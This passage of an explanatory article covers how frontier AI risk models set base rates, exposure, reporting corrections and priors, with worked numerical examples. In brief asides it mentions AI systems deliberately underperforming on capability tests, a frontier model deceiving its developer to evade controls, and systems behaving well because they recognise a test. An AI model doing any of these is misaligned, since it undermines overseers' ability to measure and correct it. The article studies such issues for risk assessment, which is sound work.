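# Wrong base rates and parameters in frontier AI risk models: how they distort incident forecasts and cost-benefit analysis, and how to find and correct them

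## What the models compute and what it means for their inputs to be wrong

Frontier AI risk models quantify the harm that the most capable general-purpose AI systems might cause. An incident-frequency model forecasts how many incidents of a given kind will occur in a period. A cost-benefit model compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it should prevent. Both come from safety engineering, where risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition from the international standards.

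Developers can use such estimates to decide whether to release a system and with which safeguards. Insurers need them to price cover, and regulators need them to judge whether the expected harm is tolerable. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) outline a division of labour in which developers build the model, independent experts audit it, and the regulator compares the result with a threshold fixed beforehand. Most published attempts still only measure what an AI system can do, which is just one input to a risk model. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessment but leave the details largely undefined. Whoever builds the model therefore also chooses the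 numbers that go into it.

### Two short equations

The incident-frequency model is, at its simplest, one multiplication:

expected incidents = base rate × exposure

The base rate is how often an event happens per unit of exposure, before adjusting for the details of a particular case. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could happen. In aviation, it is measured in flight hours. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this limit to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. For AI, the unit might be a conversation, an hour of work by an autonomous agent, or a year that a model stays in service. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents cause two incidents per million hours of work. We would then expect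 60 incidents in a year with 30 million agent-hours and 600 in a year with 300 million, even if no agent had become more dangerous.

The cost-benefit model needs more terms:

expected yearly benefit = frequency × probability that the sequence completes × harm × share of harm prevented

If the benefit exceeds the yearly cost, the safeguard pays for itself. The first three terms are the risk equation: how often something sets off a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much damage follows if it does. Cybersecurity analysts have long used much the same breakdown under other names. In FAIR, their most mature framework, the terms are threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude. A parameter is any number the modeller has to supply in either equation.

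*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) includes ransomware attacks on smaller firms among its nine scenarios. A criminal group of about ten people, with resources of around $1 million, breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application. The group copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, on average about $100,000. The scenario splits frequency into two parameters, the number of groups and the attempts each makes per year, because AI could change one without the other. The values below are made up to show the arithmetic.

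| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $57.2 million | 2.86 |

Without AI, each group makes 20 attempts a year and succeeds once, so the base rate is one successful attack per group per year. With an exposure of 100 group-years, the forecast is 100 incidents. The last column shows uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases an actor's chance of success or the harm done. The cyber report distinguishes efficacy uplift, the ratio of success probabilities (here 1.6), from volume uplift, the ratio of total attempts (here 1.3 × 1.25, also about 1.6). Multiplied together, the four increases nearly triple the damage,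 although none looks dramatic on its own.

Suppose the AI developer is considering a safeguard that would stop half of the harm its system adds. The system adds $37.2 million of harm a year, so the safeguard is worth $18.6 million a year. An analyst who mistakenly applies the same half to the full $57.2 million will value it at $28.6 million, which includes $10 million for attacks that the criminals would have carried out anyway. This overstates the safeguard's value by about half, even if every parameter in the table is correct.

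### SaferAI's six steps

The most complete published model of this kind comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. SaferAI released the method paper and the cyber report together in December 2025. The method has six steps.

The team first chose which scenarios to model. It combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possible combinations in the cyber domain, and then narrowed these to nine. It favoured attacks that have been common in the past, that are realistic for the attacker in question, and in which AI should make a noticeable difference. The nine scenarios range from amateur invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state.

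The modellers next break each scenario into the terms of the risk equation. They then break the success probability into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics". The attack succeeds only if every required step does, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success in the step before. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues give best guesses of 50% for running malicious code on the victim's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting the data. Those three steps alone bring the chance down to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 31.5%. Where any one of several routes would be enough, the model instead computes the chance that at least one succeeds.

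The third step is the baseline: what every parameter would be if attackers had no useful AI. Here base rates enter. The team took them from government agencies, security vendors, law enforcement and individual case studies, mostly covering the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI, and had an outside expert review each scenario. (A scenario in which an AI system itself escapes control has no baseline in this sense, since without the AI there is nothing to measure.)

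To estimate how AI changes the baseline, the method needs measurable signs of what an AI system can do, which SaferAI calls key risk indicators. Incident reports could serve in principle, but AI-specific ones are still too scarce for statistics, so SaferAI uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. In the fifth step, experts, or language models standing in for them, map benchmark performance to uplift by estimating what each parameter would become if a given benchmark task were the hardest that the attacker's AI could reliably solve.

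The last step combines everything in a Monte Carlo simulation. Nobody knows the parameters exactly, so each is entered as a range with a most likely value. A computer draws a value for each parameter from its range, multiplies them through, records the total damage, and repeats this many thousands of times. The distribution of totals shows how plausible each level of damage is, which supports statements of the form "there is an X% chance that the average yearly damage exceeds $Y".

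It may seem simpler to multiply the best guesses, but with lopsided ranges that gives the wrong answer. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If damage per attack has a most likely value of $100,000, a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million, the mean is about $242,000. This is more than twice the most likely value because the range extends much further above that value than below it. Expected harm depends on the mean, so a model that multiplies most likely values will tend to underestimate it when the ranges are skewed upward, as they usually are for damage.

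The simulated spread reflects how unsure the estimators are about an average year and doesn't show how bad a bad year could get. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably understates total risk where rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they would model such disasters separately. The cyber report advises against using its exact figures for decisions at this stage. Its numbers are best read as a demonstration and as specific estimates that others can dispute.

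### Noise, bias and the missing scenario

Calibration is the standard for judging all these inputs. It measures how closely stated probabilities or rates match what then happens. If a forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about two in ten should occur, and if a model forecasts 100 incidents a year, the yearly counts should scatter around 100. Checking calibration requires data on outcomes, which are few for AI incidents, so a modeller usually has to reason about how the inputs could be wrong before there is any record to compare them with.

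Some errors are noise. One expert guesses high, another low, for reasons that have nothing to do with each other. Other errors are bias, which points the same way each time. The difference matters because the usual remedy for uncertain numbers is to collect more of them and average. Write each estimate as

estimate = true value + bias + noise

where the bias is common to all the estimators and the noise is each one's own. In the average of n estimates the noise partly cancels, and its variance falls from σ² to σ²/n. The bias is the same in every term, so it passes into the average untouched. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

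bias² + σ²/n

Suppose criminal groups make 20 attempts a year, and estimators guess 6 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A single estimate is typically off by 10, the square root of 36 + 64. An average of 16 estimates is typically off by about 6.3, and an average of a thousand by about 6.0. Adding more estimators would barely reduce the error further. But the standard deviation of the average of a thousand is only about 0.25, so the modeller reports 14 attempts a year with a margin of error too narrow to include the true figure of 20.

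The effects of the two kinds of error differ just as much when probabilities are multiplied. The ransomware scenario contained twelve step probabilities. If each is 10% too high, the product is too high by a factor of about 3.1 (1.1^12). If each is off by about 10% but the directions are independent, many of the errors offset one another, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4.

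The cyber report contains an example of unintended bias. In two of its nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm was lower with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is the reasoning the language models produced with their estimates, that current AI tools would cause skilled attackers more friction than help, which might be true. The second is that the models tended to return narrower and more symmetric ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, which by itself lowers the mean. With the damage figures used above, an estimator who keeps the best guess at $100,000 but gives a range of $60,000 to $160,000 lowers the mean from $242,000 to about $103,000. Expected harm falls by 57% without any claim that attacks became less damaging. Running more simulations would estimate the lower mean more precisely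 without removing the bias.

A bias can also affect many models at once. All nine cyber scenarios estimate AI capability from benchmark results, so if the testers failed to elicit a system's full capability, or the system deliberately underperformed, all nine estimates are too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other parameter once a model represents it explicitly. They also caution that two independent methods can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is evidence against noise, but only weak evidence against a bias that the methods share.

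A missing scenario is a different kind of fault because the model has no number for it to correct. The standard way to allow for routes to harm that analysts did not think of is to add a "leak" probability to the model. SaferAI set this probability to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that its scenarios do not cover every path. If the known routes give an attack a 5% chance of success and unlisted routes would add an independent 3%, the true chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or just under 8%. A modeller who refines the 5% estimate learns nothing about the unlisted routes.

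Uplift ratios have the same problem when an attack has never happened. The cyber report gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. Without AI the number of such attackers is zero, and zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero. Someone has to propose an absolute number instead, which is harder than estimating a ratio. This example also assumes that the modeller has thought of the attack. Murray and colleagues say that their method does not apply to wholly novel threats.

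The method paper acknowledges that choosing scenarios by historical frequency favours familiar attacks, but argues that novel ones are probably a small part of the total over twelve months. That argument is reasonable for ransomware, which is well established and has thousands of past cases, but less convincing for AI systems in general. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment works in nuclear power and aerospace because engineers can specify the ways a plant or an aircraft fails, which they cannot do for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings.

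Splitting an estimate into smaller parts does not solve the problem and may make it worse. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on a general sense of how such attacks go, including routes that nobody has written down. Once the modeller splits the question into named techniques, each part is easier to estimate and check, but the total leaves out the unnamed routes. SaferAI's rule is to stop splitting when the choice of sub-steps would introduce more error than it removes, typically when data exist on how often a step succeeds but not on how.

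## Setting a base rate from recorded incidents

SaferAI could take its ransomware baseline from police forces, government agencies and security vendors, which have counted such attacks for years. AI incidents have no comparable record, so a modeller usually starts from public databases of news reports. The number of entries in a database relates to the base rate as follows:

recorded incidents = base rate × exposure × reporting probability

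The reporting probability is the chance that an incident, once it has happened, appears in the data. The modeller gets the base rate by dividing the recorded count by the other two terms. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a rising count can come from a rise in any of the three.

The two best-known sources are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Volunteers submit articles to the AIID, and human editors review them. The OECD monitor automatically sorts clusters of news stories using language models. By mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. Both draw on much the same news, so a large part of the sixfold gap in incidents probably comes from how each one defines and counts them.

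### What counts as an incident

The AIID accepts near misses as well as harms, while the OECD's definition requires that harm occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares these definitions with the narrower legal ones. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 includes one type of event that need not hurt anyone, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

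The incident frequency and the loss per incident must be based on the same definition of an incident. Suppose that in one year AI agents do real damage in 10 cases, at $1 million each, and come close in another 90. That is 100 incidents under the AIID's definition, which includes near misses, and 10 under the OECD's, which doesn't. A modeller who multiplies the AIID frequency by the OECD loss per incident gets an annual loss of $100 million, when the actual loss was $10 million.

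Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the definition as a question with four blanks: among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]? Their example covers conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts how many per calendar year involve the chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. This format defines the count and the exposure in the same sentence, so that they stay matched.

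### One campaign or eight victims

Suppose someone uses 500 agents to attack 40 companies, and the agents break into eight of them. That could count as one incident (the campaign), eight (the victims), 40 (the attempts) or 500 (the agents). Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that spreads across many deployments of one model, is one incident or many.

Any of these units can work if the rest of the model uses the same one. With a loss of $2 million per victim, the modeller can count one campaign at $16 million or eight victims at $2 million each. Counting eight incidents at $16 million each would overstate the loss eightfold. Counting victims also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If incidents happen independently, a count of n has a relative standard error of about 1/√n, which is 35% for a count of eight. Eight victims of one campaign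 are closer to a single observation, for which the error is about 100%.

The chatbot case shows how much the choice can change a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for matching incidents and separately estimated from usage data how many conversations were harmful.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Instances of harm described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000-fold |
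| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10-fold |
| Individual cases left in the OECD data after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Harmful conversations, estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Two AIID entries from 2025 account for nearly all of the jump in the second row. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. The OECD count falls so much in cleaning because many entries were duplicates or general articles on the topic. The OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a lawsuit reported a month after the death it concerns can be recorded as a second incident.

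### Choosing the reference class

A modeller takes the base rate from a set of past cases, called the reference class. A broad class has more cases, but many of them may involve systems that behave differently from the one being modelled. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most of them harmed someone other than the user. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier studied 639 incidents across AI generally and found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. An insurer that used the general class to price a chatbot's liability to third parties would probably set the price too low.

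Narrowing the class soon leaves too few cases to estimate a rate. For example, few entries fully match a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance, but many match in part because they involve adults or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question is too specific. The modeller can then widen the question and state which cases this adds.

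A reference class can also go out of date, and in AI this happens quickly. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of the relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. A forecast for 2026 based on the 2024 rate would start at more than seven times the latest rate. OpenAI measured these rates on challenging conversations, so they may be too high for ordinary ones, and the decline is more believable than any single percentage.

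### Dividing by exposure

For most AI systems, nobody publishes the exposure, so the modeller has to estimate it. In the chatbot case, Mengesha and colleagues started from ChatGPT's weekly users, about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. They used web-traffic shares to scale these figures up to all chatbots, and scaled them down to the United States, where they estimated that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to every month, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

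The number of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The result relies heavily on the assumption that other companies' users and systems resemble OpenAI's, which matters more each year as OpenAI's share of users declines. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, 58.6% of their simulations still showed exposure rising and the rate falling. Another 9.8% showed both rising, and the rest were inconclusive.

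Autonomous vehicles are a rare case where incidents can be divided by a good measure of use, because companies that test them in California must report the miles driven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 39 AIID incidents against 23.4 million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate per mile drifted down, which they read as a sign that deployment growth accounts for the incidents. The decline is weak evidence for this, since a trend of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The count also includes at least one incident that didn't arise from test driving in California, a 2021 allegation that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

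For deepfakes, the same team had to use a much rougher proxy, the number of stars (users' bookmarks) on eight GitHub projects, with older stars counting for less. Stars measure interest in the tools, but one person with one tool can make any number of fakes. Deliberate attacks are even harder to measure, because attackers do not declare their activity and failed attempts go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their framework to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, both were unclassifiable. A modeller without a good proxy should give a range for exposure instead of relying on the most easily available one.

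### Five filters between a harm and a database entry

The last term in the equation, the reporting probability, is the hardest to observe. Mengesha and colleagues describe five filters that an incident must pass before a database's maintainers can consider whether it fits the definition.

First, someone has to be able to detect the harm. Slow, diffuse harms tend to go unnoticed. Li and colleagues give the example of lost critical thinking, which builds up over months or years without any single event to report. Even companies with automated monitoring miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, and this figure excludes incidents that neither noticed.

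Next, someone has to attribute the harm to an AI system. A rejected loan applicant may know that the bank refused but not that a scoring model penalised their postcode. Harms are missed at this step when the AI system works out of sight, and cases of algorithmic bias often go unattributed until a lawsuit or an academic study reveals them. Then somebody has to record the incident, and the record has to survive. Regulators routinely investigate fatal crashes involving autonomous vehicles, but often no record exists when the sector is unregulated or the victims have no institution to complain to.

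The fourth filter is disclosure, meaning that the record reaches someone willing to report it. This filter removes failures that companies would rather keep quiet and terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for security reasons. The last filter is capture, meaning that the database picks up the report. Harms in remote places and harms reported in languages other than English are the most likely to be missed. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for about 70% of all AIID incidents in May 2024, and that the most-cited sources were mainly American and British news outlets.

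An incident reaches the database only if it passes every filter, so the pass rates multiply. With hypothetical pass rates of 80%, 70%, 70%, 50% and 50%, about one incident in ten is recorded. If new volunteers raise the capture rate from 50% to 75%, the recorded count rises by half even though the number of actual incidents has not changed.

The growth of the AI Incident Database (AIID) is hard to interpret. It held 657 incidents on 5 May 2024, 1,200 on 13 October 2025 and 1,460 by mid-2026. It therefore added about 380 incidents a year in the first interval and roughly 400 a year in the second, including some that happened in earlier years. The use of AI grew enormously over the same period. The nearly constant pace could mean that AI became much safer per use, but we would also expect it if a small group of contributors and editors can process only about 400 incidents a year, however many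 occur.

Filters also change the mix of incidents that get recorded. Suppose 1,000 minor incidents each have a 5% chance of being recorded and 10 severe ones each have a 90% chance. The database would then hold about 50 minor and 9 severe incidents, so severe ones make up 15% of the entries but only 1% of what happened. The overall reporting probability is 59 in 1,010, or about 5.8%. A modeller who divides the 9 severe entries by this average will estimate 154 severe incidents instead of 10, so each type of harm needs its own correction.

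### Estimating the reporting probability

The best way to estimate how many incidents a database misses is to compare it with a more complete record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database (AIID) from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the official record had up to 22. The two series were barely correlated (0.12), and shifting one by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20.

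Some of this mismatch is chance, because the AIID's counts are so low. But the probability that an incident was reported also changed with news coverage. Cruise suspended its driverless cars after a serious accident in October 2023. Its collisions in the official record then fell almost to zero, while AIID incidents rose because the story drew so much coverage. A modeller who multiplied the AIID's figures by a constant would have estimated that risk was rising when collisions had nearly stopped.

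Most AI harms have no mandatory record to compare with. Epidemiologists sometimes deal with this problem by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. If one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 100 appear on both, then the first list includes two thirds of the incidents on the second. If it also includes two thirds of all incidents, the total is 300. The method requires that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor probably don't meet this requirement, because both depend on the news. They will tend to include the same prominent incidents and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimated total too low, though it can still serve as a lower bound.

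### Correcting for reporting delay

Some recent incidents are missing from databases because they haven't been recorded yet. When a database files incidents by the date they occurred, its counts for the last few months therefore tend to be too low, and a modeller who fits a trend to them may mistake the delay for a fall in incidents. Nowcasting, a technique from disease surveillance, corrects for this by estimating how many incidents from each recent month have yet to be recorded.

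Abraham and colleagues first compute the delay for each past report, the time from the incident to the report. They discard impossible or extreme values (negative delays and those over five years), which are typically 8 to 13% of records. They then fit a curve to the remaining delays. A log-normal curve fitted best, meaning that most reports come quickly and a few come very late. The curve gives the share of reports that should have arrived after any given time, and the modeller divides the recent count by that share:

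corrected count = recorded so far / share expected by now

For autonomous vehicles, the fitted curve has a median delay of about 17 days, with 59% of reports arriving within 30 days, 74% within 90 and 82% within 180. If the database holds 4 incidents from a month about 90 days ago, the corrected count is 4 / 0.74, or 5.4. Abraham and colleagues correct the latest six months for vehicles and the latest four for deepfakes, windows chosen to cover 95% of the observed delays. But on the fitted curve, 18% of vehicle reports take longer than six months, so months before the correction window may remain somewhat undercounted.

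The main risk with nowcasting is that reporting delays change. The average delay for vehicles was 170 days, but the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. If reporting speeds up so that 90% of incidents are reported within 90 days, a modeller who still divides by 0.74 will overstate recent months by about 22%. Nowcasting also doesn't correct for incidents that are never reported. It estimates how many entries the database will eventually hold, so the modeller still has to divide that estimate by the probability that an incident is reported at all.

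### The corrections worked through

The following figures are invented. Assume that delayed reports have already arrived, so that only exposure and the reporting probability remain to correct.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 300 | up by half |
| Exposure | 1 | 3 | tripled |
| Reporting probability | 0.20 | 0.10 | halved |
| Recorded incidents per unit of exposure | 200 | 100 | halved |
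| True incidents | 1,000 | 3,000 | tripled |
| True incidents per unit of exposure | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |

Total harm has tripled, to 3,000 incidents, while the danger per use has not changed. Someone who looks only at the recorded count will conclude that AI has become 50% more dangerous, which overstates the change in danger per use and understates the growth in total harm. If they divide by exposure but ignore the drop in reporting, the rate will seem to have halved, and a developer might credit its safeguards with an apparent improvement that came entirely from worse reporting. Someone who corrects for reporting but forgets exposure will get the total right but wrongly infer that each use is three times as risky.

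A fourth shortcut is to measure the reporting probability once and reuse it every year. If the modeller uses 0.20 for both years, the estimated rate falls from 1,000 to 500, even though the true rate did not halve.

The errors carry over into forecasts. Suppose exposure triples again in year 3 and the reporting probability halves again, to 0.05. A forecast that assumes the recorded count will grow by another 50% gives 450 incidents. One that assumes the recorded rate will halve again gives 50 × 9, which is also 450. Both forecasts will look accurate because the database will record 450 incidents, although 9,000 will have happened.

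For comparisons over time, only the changes matter:

change in true rate = change in recorded count / (change in exposure × change in reporting probability)

Here that is 1.5 / (3 × 0.5), or 1. If the reporting probability had stayed constant, it would cancel out, and the modeller could measure the trend without knowing that probability. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute rates for this reason, but they state that the biases have to be stable.

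### The incident-to-usage index

The broadest recent attempt to measure such a trend is in an appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on AI insurance. Trout and colleagues wanted a measure like road safety's deaths per vehicle-mile. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, and the charts credit the analysis to that company. The company has a commercial interest in AI risk looking insurable, although the report also argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

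The incident side of the index averages four series. The first counts AIID incidents that involve generative or frontier AI, and the second counts US-centred lawsuits over such systems, 173 of which were filed from 2023 to 2025. The other two come from company disclosures. The OpenAI series combines notices and moderation actions under the EU's Digital Services Act with reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Anthropic series combines account bans with reports to the same centre. The usage side averages monthly Gemini users, weekly ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process (in tokens) and business spending on access to models. Spending counts double to offset the weight of the consumer measures. Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023 before averaging.

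By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 value. Leaving out any one series moved the 2025 ratio to between 11.2% and 30.9%. Leaving out two at a time gave 36 more versions, and the ratio fell in all of them except the one that omitted both the AIID and the lawsuits, where it rose sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise partly to gaps in the company data, which are almost empty for 2023. That seems right, but it also means the decline depends on the AIID and the lawsuits, the two series most affected by public attention.

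Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three yearly data points, which mix actual harms with prevented harms and legal claims. They also note that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that long chains of reasoning and Google's use of AI in ordinary searches inflate token counts. They argue that some of these flaws make their result conservative, since prevented harms and duplicate notices inflate the incident count. That holds only if the inflation grew over the period, because inflation by a constant factor cancels when each series is set to 1 in 2023.

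Leaving out one series at a time can't reveal a bias that the sources share, such as a falling reporting probability. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting "heavily dominates" in the AIID as AI failures become routine and stop making news. This would push the ratio down even if the systems had not improved. If the reporting probability stayed constant, the ratio's fall to 19.6% means the true rate fell by about 80%. If the reporting probability halved, the true rate fell by about 61%. If the reporting probability dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, the true rate hardly changed.

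The index also compares consumer incidents with business spending, and incidents at some companies with usage at others. Only one comparison in the appendix takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%, while the full index fell by an average of about 56% a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection at OpenAI may be hiding some real improvement. Even so, a modeller who needs a trend for a base rate should treat the 80% decline as one end of a range and include a case with little or no improvement.

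## Estimating the rate of events that have rarely or never happened

The corrections in the previous section start from a recorded count, which is often zero for the most harmful events. Dividing zero by exposure and reporting probability still gives zero, and a modeller who uses that as the base rate will conclude that no safeguard is worth buying. The modeller instead has to estimate how high the rate could be even though the event hasn't happened yet, and look for other evidence to narrow the range.

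### What zero events prove

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the true probability of failure per test is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the resulting 95% upper bound, 3/n, the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so ten million uses could still result in about 3,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

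The 3/n bound is an upper limit on the rate, not a best guess. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators use it to assign frequencies to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, and warns that the result can be higher than the true frequency. If none of 300 trial patients had a side effect, its bound is 1 in 100, largely because the trial was small. A modeller who enters 3/n as the expected rate of an AI incident also mistakes an upper limit for an estimate.

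The bound can also be too low when failures go undetected. For drug trials with no recorded harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If an automated judge recognises only half of an AI system's failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Independent trials are harder to get than a large n. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 tasks with 100 attempts each, and the task almost entirely determines the outcome. The developer then has about 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers reported. The OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic's denominator was a number of tasks, each with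 30 attempts. Neither count can go directly into the formula as the number of independent trials. A reported "0%" with no denominator may not mean zero failures, since 40 failures in 10,000 tests also rounds to 0%.

The dependence is worst if the system behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. All the results then follow from one decision, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that this limits what they can reveal, however many sources of evidence the tester combines. The same paper proves that, for any fixed definition of harm and any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety. For example, a system that fails once in a million uses has a 90% chance of showing no failures in 100,000 tests, which is the same result a flawless system would give.

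A broader definition of failure gives the tester more events to count. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures under three definitions: harmful responses only, harmful responses plus any other failure to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish. The broader counts are easier to estimate, but a modeller who uses them must also use a lower average loss per failure.

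The methods above apply to a failure that the tester has already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead bounds the chance that the next input produces a type of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound holds throughout testing, so a developer can check it repeatedly and stop testing once it falls below a threshold. In its simplest form, the method assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as inputs in later use, but attackers have good reason to choose inputs that don't follow that distribution.

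### Why the prior decides the answer

A cost-benefit model needs an expected rate as well as a bound. The usual approach combines a Poisson model, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate, with a prior, the probability distribution that the modeller held for the rate before seeing the data. A gamma distribution is convenient for the prior because its two parameters, a and b, act like a events in b years of earlier observation. After k events in T years, the mean estimate is

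mean rate = (a + k) / (b + T)

Suppose a type of model has been in service for three model-years with no incident. The table compares two standard default priors with two invented ones that reflect an opinion about the incident rate.

| Prior | a | b | Mean rate per year | 95% upper bound | Chance of an incident in the next model-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 13% |
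| Flat | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Optimistic | 1 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 4% |
| Pessimistic | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 31% |

The flat prior treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand, and its upper bound matches the rule of three (3/3 = 1). The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near zero. Statisticians like it because the answer doesn't depend on whether the modeller works with the rate or its logarithm. Neither default reflects any knowledge about AI, yet choosing the flat prior over the Jeffreys prior doubles the expected rate and so doubles the value of a safeguard. Across the whole table, the mean varies ninefold. With 30 incidents in the three years, the two defaults would give nearly the same mean, 10.3 a year for the flat prior and 10.2 for the Jeffreys prior.

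The prior matters so much because three years without an incident is evidence against high rates but barely distinguishes between low ones. If the true rate is 0.01 a year, the chance of seeing no incidents in three years is 97%. If it is 0.001, the chance is 99.7%. A modeller who thought these two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the first a probability of 49% and the second 51%. But if each incident costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year at the first rate and $1 million at the second.

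A modeller with so little data should therefore show the result under several priors and explain where each came from. The three model-years also have to belong to one reference class, because a chatbot's two years without an incident are weak evidence about a successor that can run code and spend money. The same formula can update the estimate when incidents occur, but the modeller can't wait for the rarest events to happen.

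### Forecasting from queries that almost failed

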